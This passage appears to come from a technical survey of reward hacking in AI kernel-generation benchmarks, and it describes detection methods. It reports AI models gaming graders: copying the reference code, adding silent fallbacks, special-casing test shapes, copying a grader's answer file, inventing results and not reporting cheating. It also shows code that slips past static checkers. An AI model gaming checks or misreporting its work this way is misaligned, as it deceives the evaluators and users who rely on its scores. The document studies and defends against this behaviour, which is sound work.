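Even where the rules permit partial replacement, a submission can follow them and achieve almost nothing. *Dr. Kernel* uses the term "lazy optimization" for a correct kernel that replaces a trivial step and leaves the costly ones to PyTorch. In its example, the model wrote a Triton kernel for a sum over channels and kept PyTorch's operators for everything else. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. (A caption in the paper also gives the share as 0.0014, which would be 0.14%, still a negligible amount.)

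The arithmetic limits what such a kernel can gain. Suppose the replaced step takes a fraction f of the reference's time and everything else stays the same. Even if the new kernel took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed

```
1 / (1 - f)

f = 2%:     at most 1.02
f = 16.7%:  at most 1.20
```

To run 1.2 times as fast as the reference, a submission has to save a sixth of the reference's time. A kernel for a step that takes 2% of that time can save at most 2%, which can still be enough to beat the reference and count towards fast_1. A threshold of 1.2 is therefore better than a threshold of 1 at separating submissions that only replace a minor step from those that speed up a larger share of the work.

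*Dr. Kernel* applies both thresholds to AutoTriton. The figures below are percentages of all submissions. Plain copies of the reference should not inflate them, because the evaluation counts submissions that fail a reward-hacking check as incorrect.

| Model | Level 1, at least as fast as the reference | Level 1, at least 1.2 times as fast | Level 2, at least as fast as the reference | Level 2, at least 1.2 times as fast |
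|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 4.5 | 3.6 | 30.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 46.7 | 28.6 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.5 | 13.5 | 50.0 | 26.7 |

At the higher threshold, AutoTriton loses 70% of its successes on Level 2 but only 20% on Level 1. GPT-5 loses 39% on Level 2. Lazy optimization would produce this pattern, because a Level 1 task has only one operator, so a model can't replace a quick step and leave the slow ones in PyTorch.

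The figures measure speed, though, not which operators each kernel covered. A model can write a kernel for every step and gain only 10% in speed. Timing noise may also put a submission over the threshold when it is only about as fast as the reference.

Whether a submission counts as faster also depends on the reference. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, can fuse operators automatically, which removes many of the easy gains. When the reference was compiled, the share of GPT-5's Level 2 submissions that were faster fell from 46.7% to 22.1%, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's share fell from 50.0% to 20.5%.

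Using library code for the most time-consuming step can still be a sound decision. Li and colleagues found reasoning traces in which models predicted that PyTorch's convolution would be hard to beat and switched to easier operators. They attributed this to a lack of confidence. *Dr. Kernel* gives a simpler explanation. During training, its models tried to write convolutions in Triton but could not match cuDNN's performance, so they concentrated on fusing the other steps.

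The paper's example of good fusion also keeps PyTorch's convolution, but its generated kernels account for 86.15% of the GPU's running time. If the task requires the model to write every operator, both this program and the one with the channel sum are partial delegation under the strict definition. The useful difference between them is how much of the computation the model implemented itself.

The share of running time spent in the model's own kernels helps measure how much of the work they do, but it is a poor rule on its own because a slower kernel gets a larger share. If PyTorch's operators take 9 milliseconds and the model's ReLU kernel takes 1, the kernel's share is 10%. If the kernel were ten times slower, its share would rise to 53%.

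### Repair by degeneration

A model can also avoid the hard part of a task without calling any library. Suppose it has to repair a fast version of the running example, in which threads share tiles of W but one instruction is missing:

```
# broken
for each tile of W:
    copy part of the tile into shared memory
    # missing: wait until all threads have copied their parts
    for k in tile:
        acc = acc + x[row, k] * tile[k, col]
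    wait until all threads have finished with the tile

# "repaired"
for k in 0 .. K-1:
    acc = acc + x[row, k] * W[k, col]
```

The proper repair adds the missing wait. The second version instead removes the tiles, which eliminates the bug but also the speed the tiles provided. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "repair by degeneration" for cases like this, where the model passes the tests by abandoning the optimised structure instead of finding the fault.

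Li and colleagues' benchmark has 213 debugging tasks, some from KernelBench and others built around advanced kernels such as FlashAttention-2. Each task starts from a broken program that a language model wrote. The model under test receives the original request, the broken code, the error log and the commands that build and test the program, and it may edit one file. Li and colleagues kept only failures that reproduced reliably, that at least one of the tested models could repair, and that required more than fixing a typo. They tested seven models, giving each up to five attempts per task.

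A repair passes if it is correct and its speedup over the task's reference reaches a chosen threshold. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the tasks with no speed requirement, but only 15.5% with a threshold of 1.5. Across the seven models, the pass rate fell by 8.5 to 40.0 percentage points.

Li and colleagues caution that this drop alone does not establish degeneration, because the references may be hard to beat or the models' first attempts may already be slow. They therefore compared the speed of kernels that passed on the first attempt with that of kernels that passed only after repair. Overall, about a third of the repaired kernels were slower than the reference, with a range of 9.1% to 56.2% across models.

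These rates are indirect evidence because they count slow programs without recording whether each repair removed an optimisation from the broken code. Some tasks may have been harder, so that even a faithful repair was slow.

The simplified kernel above still computes the matrix product, the bias and the ReLU, so K equals R and the repair is not delegation. However, it discards the design that made the original worth repairing, which R does not describe. If the model had replaced the broken kernel with `torch.matmul`, the repair would also have been delegation.

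### What a task has to specify

Most of these disputes come from requirements that nobody wrote down. A reviewer or a program can apply the rule consistently only if the task's author has answered several questions in advance:

- **Which operators must the submitted kernels compute?** If the model may choose, the task needs a minimum. The author can state it as a number of operators or as a share of the reference's running time. A share of the submission's own time would favour slow kernels.
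- **Which ready-made code may a submission use, and where?** Functions that run inside a kernel, templates such as CUTLASS, libraries called from the CPU and precompiled binaries each need an answer.
- **What may the glue code do to the data?** Allocation is uncontroversial. The cuBLASLt program above also converts its inputs to 16-bit numbers and rearranges them in memory through PyTorch, which launches further library kernels.
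- **Does a better formula count if it needs no kernel?** The diagonal matrix turns on this.
- **What is the reference time, and how large a speedup matters?** A gain over ordinary PyTorch may vanish against `torch.compile`.
- **In a repair task, what must survive?** The author can name the structure to keep, such as the use of tiles, or require the repair to reach a given speed.
- **What does an incomplete kernel earn?** It could earn nothing, or credit for the operators it covers.

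For the running example, a strict set of answers fits in a few lines:

```
Required in submitted kernels:   matrix product, bias, ReLU
Allowed inside those kernels:    CUDA device functions, CUTLASS templates
Allowed in glue code:            allocation, reshaping, kernel launches
Forbidden:                       any other library call that computes
                                 a required operator
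Reference time:                  the reference under torch.compile
Incomplete kernels:              no credit
```

Under these terms, a matrix kernel built from CUTLASS templates passes if it also applies the bias and the ReLU. The cuBLASLt binding and the custom ReLU after `torch.matmul` both fail.

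## Why the bypass counts as reward hacking

Under a strict specification like the one in the running example, a submission that delegates breaks a written rule. That alone does not make it reward hacking, which means earning a score without serving the purpose of the score. A submission can do this without breaking any rule, and some rule violations don't improve the score.

### Definitions

The broader term is specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They also compare such agents to a student who gets the right answers by copying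 homework, without learning anything.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a test suite for AI agents that use tools, reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that target the reward or its measurement. Delegation satisfies the literal specification, which requires the same output in less time, and it exploits the measurement, because the harness does not record which code produced the output.

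Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the system actually receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

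```
J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B)    and    J_true(A) < J_true(B)
```

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns 1 and cleaning both other rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot's reward is no longer hackable relative to what the owner values. The robot may still clean the attic instead of the kitchen, but this leaves the owner equally well off, and the definition does not count ties.

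For kernels, let the proxy reward be the share of tasks with correct outputs, and let the true reward be the share for which the model wrote a working kernel. Policy A copies the reference every time, so it scores 100% on the proxy and 0% on the true reward. Policy B always writes a kernel and succeeds half the time, so it scores 50% on both. The pair of rewards is hackable because they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

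That result alone is weak evidence against a benchmark. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the trained policy will perform well or badly. The case against delegation therefore also needs evidence that models do delegate, which the published submissions provide.

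*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than a base policy achieves. For a self-driving car, the base policy could be ordinary human driving, and for a kernel model it could be the model before reinforcement learning. If the model wrote working kernels for 10% of tasks before training and 2% afterwards, because it had learned to copy the reference, that would count as reward hacking. If it still wrote working kernels for 10% of tasks and copied the reference on all the others, its score would rise to 100% and the definition would not apply. The definition is therefore a reasonable test of whether training made the model worse, but not of whether its benchmark score reflects its ability to write kernels.

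### The argument

The case for calling delegation reward hacking has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the output and the running time.
2. People use the reward to obtain a new kernel, or to measure or train a model's ability to write one.
3. Delegation earns the reward without producing the kernel or exercising the ability.

It follows that a model can raise its score by delegating while the purpose of the score goes unmet.

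Delegating the work instead of writing the requested kernel counts as reward hacking under KernelBench's original scoring. EvoKernel's reward also depends on a screen for shortcuts. A submission that the screen catches is a failed attempt to game the reward, so under EvoKernel only delegation that gets past the screen counts as reward hacking.

The same submission can be reward hacking if the user wants a new kernel and a success if they only want a faster program. Someone who asks for a new kernel already has the PyTorch reference, because it is part of the task, so a copy gives them back their own code. If someone wants a faster program by any means, a well-chosen cuBLASLt call or a better formula achieves the goal, and a reward based on output and time measures the right thing.

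A plain copy shows only that the model can write a valid Python class, which is not what a kernel benchmark is meant to test. With partial delegation, the model has done some of the required work, but giving it full credit is a mistake.

Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern in other kinds of evaluation when it searched its past test logs. One of CAISI's cybersecurity benchmarks asks models to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the grader accepted the result. At least 4.8% of the logs for that benchmark were successes of this kind.

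Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming" and distinguish it from "solution contamination", in which a model obtains an answer it should not have seen. Delegation is grader gaming, because the kernel task openly supplies the reference and the model is allowed to read it. The problem is that the grader accepts the reference as an answer.

### What copying earns

How strongly a reward encourages delegation depends on its formula. *Dr. Kernel* trains its models with

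```
R = C + C * speedup
```

where C is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and the speedup counts up to a maximum of 3. Without a check for shortcuts, a copy of the reference is correct every time and runs at about the reference's speed, so it earns about 1 + 1 = 2. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p and then runs s times as fast as the reference earns, on average,

```
p * (1 + s)

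which is more than 2 only if    p > 2 / (1 + s)
```

| Speedup of a working kernel | Reward when it works | Success rate at which honest work matches copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 3.0 or more | 4.0 | 50% |

A kernel that works but runs slower than PyTorch earns less reward than a copy, even if the model never fails. At a speedup of 1.2, writing kernels earns more on average than copying only if the model fails on fewer than about one attempt in eleven. If the model fails more than half the time, it earns less than it would by copying, however fast its working kernels are.

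*Dr. Kernel* also reports that when reinforcement learning began, after a first round of training on examples, 8.8% of its 8-billion-parameter model's submissions on Level 2 were correct and at least as fast as the reference. Only these would have earned 2 or more, so a copy would have outscored the other 91%. The share reached 46.0% by the end of training, so a copy would still have outscored more than half of the submissions.

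The training method compares attempts at the same task with one another. It samples 16 attempts and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. A positive result makes that kind of answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose one of the 16 attempts is a copy, three are working kernels with a speedup of 1.2, and twelve are kernels that fail:

```
copy:               2.0 - 0.44 = +1.56
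working kernels:    2.2 - 0.43 = +1.77   each
failed kernels:     0.0 - 0.57 = -0.57   each

all 15 honest attempts together:  -1.56
```

Training reinforces working kernels slightly more than the copy. However, a model has more control over whether it attempts a kernel than over whether the kernel works, and training discourages honest attempts as a group while reinforcing the copy.

Repeated attempts can widen the gap in reward between copying the reference and trying to write a kernel. *Dr. Kernel* gives its models up to three turns per task and credits each turn with its own reward plus those from all later turns. A model that copies the reference three times earns a credit of 6 for its first turn, while one that fails twice and then produces a kernel with a speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2.

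These calculations apply only when there is no check for shortcuts. *Dr. Kernel* sets C to 0 when a submission runs no Triton kernel, so a plain copy earns nothing and an honest attempt has a higher expected reward at any success rate above zero. The paper later adds a reward term, worth at most 1, for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels. Without the check, this term would lower the break-even success rate from 91% to 63% for a kernel that does all the work at a speedup of 1.2, so copying would still give most models a higher expected reward.

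### How often honest attempts succeed

The break-even rates matter most where kernels are hard to write. Zheng and colleagues compared three models' pass@4 rates in CUDA and Ascend C. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the three.

Pass@4 is higher than p, the success rate of a single attempt. Four attempts can solve at most four times as many tasks as one, so the average p is between a quarter of pass@4 and pass@4.

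| GPT-5.2 on | Pass@4 | Possible range for average p |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, Level 1 | 92% | 23% to 92% |
| CUDA, Level 2 | 90% | 22.5% to 90% |
| Ascend C, Level 1 | 14% | 3.5% to 14% |
| Ascend C, Level 2 | 2% | 0.5% to 2% |

Under *Dr. Kernel*'s formula without the check, the CUDA figures don't settle whether an honest attempt earns more than a copy. At a p of 92%, an honest attempt would earn more on average for any speedup above 1.17, while at 23% it would earn less at any speedup. At the Ascend figures, a copy always earns more. Even if every working kernel reached the maximum speedup, a p of 14% would earn 0.56 on average, compared with 2 for a copy. In a separate test with 30 independent attempts per task, GPT-5.2's first attempts solved 9% of the Level 1 tasks in Ascend C and 1% of the Level 2 tasks, which is within these ranges.

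The other two models did worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 50% in CUDA to 8% in Ascend C on Level 1, and Qwen3-Coder-30B from 46% to 7%. Neither solved any Level 2 tasks in Ascend C.

The comparison is only an illustration, because the two projects differ in most respects. *Dr. Kernel* trains small models to write Triton for NVIDIA GPUs. EvoKernel uses GPT-5.2 without training it, and has its own reward and a screen for shortcuts. Without the screen, its first reward, +1 for a working kernel and −1 for a failure, would favour copying even more strongly. A copy would earn 1 every time, while a real attempt to write the kernel would earn 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that it works. That average is less than 1 unless the model never fails.

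Speed would be another incentive to use the bypass on this hardware, because many of EvoKernel's finished kernels were still slower than the PyTorch version for Ascend. On a set of 70 attention operators, the system wrote correct kernels for 78.6%, but its fast_1, the share of operators with a kernel that is both correct and faster than the PyTorch version, was only 21.8%.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. A model may write one kernel reliably and have almost no chance with another, so the reward would favour honest work on the easy task and copying on the hard one. Thaman found a similar pattern in agents working on data and programming tasks. Models that almost never used exploits on the standard versions used them more often on harder ones, where an honest solution was less feasible.

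### "The output is correct, so nobody is harmed"

Delegated code is less dangerous than a faked result because it gives correct answers in a real network. Krakovna and colleagues accept that an exploit can be a good sign for researchers who only want to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward.

The bypass harms people who rely on the score. Imagine two models that can each write working kernels for 40 out of 100 tasks. On the other 60, one submits its broken kernels and scores 40% overall, while the other submits copies of the reference and scores 100%. A company that chose the second model for its higher score would pay for an ability the model does not have. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, likewise says that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

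An agent can also produce a correct result in a single run without doing the work honestly, so Thaman scores correctness and honest work separately. In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes roughly eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. Its output was correct but didn't show whether o3 could search the log.

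### "The prompt did not forbid it"

Keeping some of PyTorch's operators is not reward hacking when the task allows it, as KernelBench does. Definitions of cheating differ on cases the rules don't address. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. NIST judges a solution by the evaluator's intent, so a solution can be cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule.

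NIST's approach suits measurement because a score that counts copies as kernels is misleading whether or not the prompt mentioned copies. If the prompt didn't mention them, however, that does affect who is to blame. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and a benchmark that never says what the kernel must compute is a clear example of such a task.

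Relying on intent is a problem because evaluators who dislike a solution can decide afterward that they never intended it. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable exploit from a welcome surprise. They place both on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37, AlphaGo's unexpected move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, at the other. The rewritten diagonal-matrix product lies somewhere between them. A copy of the reference is much easier to place, because it gives users only the code they already had. For the cases in between, Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt.

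### "A fallback is sound engineering"

A fallback to PyTorch can be sensible in production, but in a benchmark it hides whether the kernel works.

It also changes what a model can earn. Suppose that every failed kernel raises an error, that the switch to PyTorch costs no time, and that nothing checks for shortcuts. *Dr. Kernel*'s formula then gives a submission with a fallback, on average,

```
p * (1 + s) + (1 - p) * 2  =  2 + p * (s - 1)
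```

If a kernel works 10% of the time and has a speedup of 1.2 when it does, its expected reward is 2.02 with the fallback and 0.22 without it. As long as working kernels are faster than PyTorch, a kernel with the fallback earns more than either a plain copy of the PyTorch code or a kernel without the fallback, so this reward favours adding a fallback to every file.

A benchmark can allow a fallback in the code but disable it during the test, or count a run that uses it as a failure. Production teams need a similar safeguard, because a silent fallback can leave a broken kernel in service for months while everyone assumes it works.

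### "It could not do better, and it meant no harm"

The formal definitions give some support to the claim about ability. If a model has no chance of writing a kernel for a task, copying and trying both yield a true reward of 0. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition this is a tie, so these two policies do not show that the rewards are hackable. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* would not count the behaviour either, because the base policy could do no better.

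Even if the model cannot write the kernel, the copy distorts the measurement, because it passes where a failed attempt would correctly score 0. It is also hard to know whether the model could have done better. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved no Level 2 tasks in Ascend C in four attempts, but on a mixed set of 50 tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 58% when it had access to the examples and notes that EvoKernel had collected with GPT-5.2. If copies had earned full credit, nobody would have had a reason to look for such help.

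Whether reward hacking requires intent depends on the definition. A narrow definition would count only cases in which the model knew it was departing from what the user wanted. NIST explicitly declines to analyse whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution went against the task's implicit expectations. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that matters for real-world use. Thaman likewise classifies runs by the agent's logged actions. AISI also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

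A narrow definition would be hard to apply. In Thaman's tests, models explicitly justified 72% of the exploits in their written reasoning, often presenting them as ordinary problem-solving. One DeepSeek model, asked to train and evaluate a classifier, invented plausible results, submitted an empty model file, and described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time constraints. AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests often did not reason about their cheating in writing, and did not reliably report it when asked.

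If a model writes a good kernel but forgets to call it, the submission counts as reward hacking under one kind of definition but not the other. The submission still delegates the work, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would knowingly deceive a user. A file that launches a kernel to multiply the finished result by one looks more deliberate, but the code alone cannot show what the model understood.

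## Detecting the bypass by reading the code

A static check, which examines the source code without running it, is the least demanding way to look for delegation. It needs no accelerator and takes little time, so a project can check every submission and compile only those that pass.

A static check can miss a bypass or reject legitimate code. No static check can avoid both mistakes on every program, because whether a line runs can depend on any computation before it. Zheng and colleagues never compile or test a submission that fails EvoKernel's screen, so legitimate code that is wrongly rejected there never gets tested.

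### Searching for words

For Triton, the crudest rule requires the file to contain the marker `@triton.jit`. Woo and colleagues use this rule as the first layer of their checker and show an example of a file that fails it. The file imports Triton, includes a comment that a custom kernel "would be needed (not provided here)", and returns the result of PyTorch's average pooling.

Any file with a marked function passes this rule, even if the function is never called, as happened with AutoTriton's kernels. The rule can also reject legitimate kernels, because an author can import the marker directly and write it as `@jit`.

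Baronio and colleagues studied how their model cheated and wrote strict rules against it, which they apply before compiling a submission. One rule requires the code to use inline CUDA. Their printed examples of cheating suggest also searching for `try` and `except`, which a fallback needs, and `pass`, which can be the whole body of a class that inherits everything from the reference.

KernelBench also has a checker of this kind, which simonguozirui (2025) describes in *Kernel Static Checker* as a set of regular expressions (patterns for matching text). It looks for known bypasses, such as fallbacks and inheritance from the reference. Depending on the user's settings, it also forbids some high-level PyTorch operators and checks that the submission uses the required language.

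The checker returns errors for patterns the project strictly prohibits and warnings for those it treats only as suspicious. This distinction suits KernelBench, where a call to `torch.matmul` may be a legitimate choice. *kernelbench tinker*, which connects the benchmark to a reinforcement-learning system, also uses the warnings to calculate the reward.

simonguozirui warns that the list of patterns is "by no means complete" and does not replace runtime checks. The table applies some simple word searches to the running example. More careful patterns would make fewer mistakes, but they would have exceptions of their own.

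| Rule | Bypass it catches | Bypass it misses | Honest code it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file must contain `@triton.jit` | A copy of the reference with no kernel | A kernel that nothing calls | A kernel with the marker `@jit` |
| No `torch.matmul` | A direct call | `x @ W` or `x.matmul(W)` | A comment naming the call that the kernel replaces |
| No `torch.nn` | A ready-made layer | `torch.relu(x @ W + b)` | The import that `ModelNew` needs |
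| No `try` or `except` | A fallback after an error | An `if` that always picks the library | Code that retries the kernel with smaller tiles |
| No `pass` | An empty class that inherits from the reference | The same class with a docstring as its body | A comment such as "second pass over the row" |

A project that applied the ban on `torch.nn` literally would reject every submission, because `ModelNew` has to be a PyTorch module. If the rule exempts the import line, the file can still call the banned layers through the short name `nn`.

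### Parsing the code

A parser avoids some of these mistakes by turning source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which every call, definition and operator is a separate node. The tree omits comments, and a rule can apply to one method at a time. The MindSpore AKG project's *CodeChecker* documentation describes a static checker that combines parsing with text patterns. It requires the file to define and launch a kernel, and rejects a `forward` method that calls PyTorch's computing functions.

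Zheng and colleagues check EvoKernel's binding and its Python module separately. The binding must contain the text `EXEC_NPU_CMD`, the command that launches a kernel on the NPU. A plain C++ copy of the reference fails because it launches nothing. However, a binding that launches an empty kernel passes, and one that only mentions the command in a comment may also pass. A legitimate binding that launches its kernel through a differently named command would fail.

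In the function that the binding exposes to Python, calls that start with `at::` or `torch::` may only allocate memory. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, this rule does not guarantee that the binding avoids the heavy work, although they write that it does. C++ tensors have methods, so the binding can compute `x.matmul(W)` without either prefix. It can also put a forbidden call in a helper function outside the body that the checker scans. If the list of permitted functions omits `at::transpose`, a legitimate binding might fail for calling it, even though it does no arithmetic and only changes the order in which later code reads a matrix.

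The checker examines the Python module using a simplified syntax tree. The module must define `ModelNew` and call the compiled library, `custom_ops_lib`. Its `forward` method may not call functions such as `torch.matmul`, or any ready-made layer created in the constructor. To enforce the ban on layers, the checker has to read the constructor together with `forward`, because the call `self.conv(x)` does not show what `self.conv` is.

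When a submission breaks this rule, the error message includes the name of the offending call and an instruction to write a custom kernel instead. EvoKernel stores these messages in its memory with the code, so later attempts can use them.

The rule for `forward` also has gaps. A syntax tree represents `x @ self.W` as an operator, so a rule that covers only function calls would miss it. It could also miss PyTorch operations that `forward` runs through another method of the class.

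A submission can satisfy all of these rules, as the paper describes them, and still delegate everything:

```
Tensor linear_relu_launch(Tensor x, Tensor W, Tensor b) {
    Tensor z = x.matmul(W).add(b).relu();    // PyTorch does the work
    Tensor y = at::empty_like(z);            // permitted allocation
    EXEC_NPU_CMD(copy_kernel, z, y);         // required launch
    return y;
}
```

The binding launches a kernel and uses `at::` only to allocate memory, and the Python module looks the same as one from a genuine solution. Another rule could ban `.matmul(`, but the model could then write `.mm(`, another PyTorch method that multiplies matrices.

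### Following the calls

Tehrani and colleagues use static reachability analysis to catch kernels that nothing calls. The analysis starts from the class that the harness runs and follows names through the file:

```
found   = {}
to_read = [ModelNew]

while to_read is not empty:
    take one definition from to_read
    for each name in it that is not yet in found:
        add the name to found
        if it names a top-level function or class:
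            add that definition to to_read

accept if found contains at least one kernel
```

In a genuine Triton version of the running example, `ModelNew` refers to `linear_relu_launch`, whose body refers to the kernel `linear_relu`. The search ends when there are no new names, and the file passes because the search has reached the kernel. If `forward` contains only a copy of the reference, the search never finds `linear_relu`, and the submission gets a reward of 0. The analysis also recognises CUDA kernels that the file registers through PyTorch's compilation utility.

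The analysis shows only that a chain of names leads to a kernel, although Tehrani and colleagues present it as a way to enforce that the code contains a kernel "that is actually launched during evaluation". The table applies the analysis to the six kinds of cheating they observed.

| Kind of cheating | Rule requiring `@triton.jit` | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel, with no Triton code in the file | Rejects | Rejects |
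| Forgotten kernel, which nothing calls | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ghost optimization, in a branch that never runs | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unused output | Accepts | Accepts |
| Identity kernel, which copies the result | Accepts | Accepts |
| No-op kernel, which adds zero or multiplies by one | Accepts | Accepts |

The ghost optimization passes because the analysis reads both branches of an `if` without working out which one will run. The last three kinds pass because they do launch a kernel.

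Partial delegation also passes, since one reachable kernel is enough. Woo and colleagues show a submission that runs PyTorch's 3D convolution and then calls a Triton kernel to add the bias. With the default settings the layer has no bias, so the kernel never runs. If there were a bias, PyTorch's layer would add it and the kernel would add it again. The analysis would accept this file because `forward` refers to the function that launches the kernel.

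The analysis can also reject code that does use its kernels. Suppose a file has a dictionary of kernels, one for each tile size, and `forward` picks one based on the input's shape. The analysis reads only the bodies of functions and classes, so it would find the dictionary's name but not the kernels inside it.

### Asking a language model where the mathematics is

A programmer who reads the whole file can usually see that a kernel only copies an already computed result. Several projects give this job to an LLM auditor, a language model that reads the submission and decides whether the kernel does the required work.

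EvoKernel's auditor receives only submissions that have passed the fixed rules. Its prompt contains the operator's name, the PyTorch reference and the generated code. The auditor may use the reference only to determine what the operator is meant to do.

It then searches `kernel_src` for code that "clearly resembles" the reference's logic and returns true or false, with a short reason focused on where the logic is.

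For the copy kernel above, the auditor should find the matrix product, the addition and the ReLU in the binding, and only a copy in `kernel_src`. The submission is therefore invalid. Telling the auditor to ignore bugs does little harm, because the correctness test detects numerical mistakes better than a language model does.

The word "resembles" could cause mistakes in both directions. A kernel for the diagonal-matrix task could use the better formula, which scales each row by one number instead of multiplying matrices, and an auditor might decide that it is unrelated to the reference. An auditor could also pass a convincing matrix kernel after failing to notice that the binding discards its output. The prompt does not tell the auditor to ignore comments, so a false comment about what the kernel does could influence the verdict.

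The fixed rules also differ slightly from the prompt. The prompt allows a binding to launch the kernel through `EXEC_NPU_CMD` "or similar", but under the fixed rules a binding without that exact text never reaches the auditor.

Woo and colleagues build a similar combination into TritonRL's reward:

```
valid              = syntax * func
correctness reward = valid * correct
speed reward       = valid * min(speedup, 2)
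```

`syntax`, `func` and `correct` are each 0 or 1, so a submission that fails either validity check earns no reward. `syntax` checks for `@triton.jit`. `func` combines a linter, a program that applies fixed rules to code, with a language model as judge. The linter looks for calls to Triton kernels and flags reliance on PyTorch modules. The judge is Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model being trained.

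The judge works from five rules:

- Triton code must contain all of the core computation. For a matrix product, for example, the prompt forbids `torch.matmul`, `@` and `torch.nn.Linear`.
- The kernel must do more than copy its input, add zero or multiply by one.
- The kernel must not leave out any necessary step. A kernel for LayerNorm has to compute the mean and the variance, for instance.
- The operation must be substantial enough for a custom kernel to bring a meaningful gain in speed.
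- The kernel should make efficient use of the GPU's parallel threads.

The last two rules have little to do with cheating. A genuine kernel can be slow because it uses few threads, and a simple operator may leave no room for speedup. EvoKernel's auditor has a narrower task, and its verdicts are easier to interpret.

TritonRL's evaluation prompt also conflicts with the judge's rules. It gives the model "complete freedom" to choose which operators to replace and lets it leave the others unchanged. If the model follows this instruction and keeps PyTorch's convolution, the judge marks it as cheating. The training instruction, which is to replace as many operators as possible, is closer to the judge's rules. The worked example in the evaluation prompt may also break the fourth rule, because its kernel only adds two tensors.

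It is also unclear how strictly the judge should read the first rule, which forbids delegating "any part of the computation" to high-level PyTorch functions. Woo and colleagues include among their successes a kernel for mean squared error that runs three times as fast as the reference. The kernel adds up the squared errors, and the Python code then uses a PyTorch operation to divide the total by the number of entries. The division takes almost no time, and rejecting the kernel for it would be silly, but EvoKernel's ban on mathematics in the glue code would cover it.

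Tehrani and colleagues at Makora use GPT-5 to judge submissions that pass the reachability analysis. The prompt lists the known kinds of cheating and adds a label, `unknown_category`, for anything new. Fixed rules have no such catch-all, because someone has to notice a trick before writing a pattern for it.

| Project | Checks before the language model | What the language model decides |
|---|---|---|
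| EvoKernel | Text search and simplified parsing | Whether the mathematics is in the kernel and host files |
| TritonRL | Linter for kernel calls and PyTorch modules | Whether the code breaks any of five rules |
| Makora | Reachability analysis | Whether the code fits a known kind of cheating or a new one |

A project can also use a judge to improve its fixed rules. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* presents a system for live kernel competitions that combines rules from experts, a limit on physically possible speeds and an adversarial LLM judge. When the judge is highly confident in a finding, the finding becomes a fixed rule. The rule takes little compute to run and people can inspect it, but if the judge was wrong, the same error will recur on every similar file.

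### How far two judges agree

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge the same kernels. The researchers first made KernelBench harder to game by timing the PyTorch reference with TF32 switched on (a faster mode for matrix products on recent NVIDIA GPUs) and by testing each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

The negative inputs expose a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for the ReLU task, which returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's shape. None of the original inputs were negative, so the kernel's output was correct, and the harness recorded a 374x speedup.

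After these changes, 453 kernels still passed every test and ran faster than the reference. Each was a model's fastest correct kernel from five attempts at a task. The paper's leaderboard covers seven models, but according to its appendix these kernels came from five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each kernel independently. Both received the same prompt, the reference, the submitted code and the measured gains in speed and memory.

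Each judge chose one of five labels: `LEGITIMATE`, `SPEED_HACK`, `MEMORY_HACK`, `SPEED_AND_MEMORY_HACK` or `UNCERTAIN`. The table shows how many kernels each judge flagged as a hack.

| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not | 34 | 405 | 439 |
| Total | 40 | 413 | 453 |

The judges agreed on 411 kernels, or 91%, but both flagged so few that they would have agreed on most kernels by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

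```
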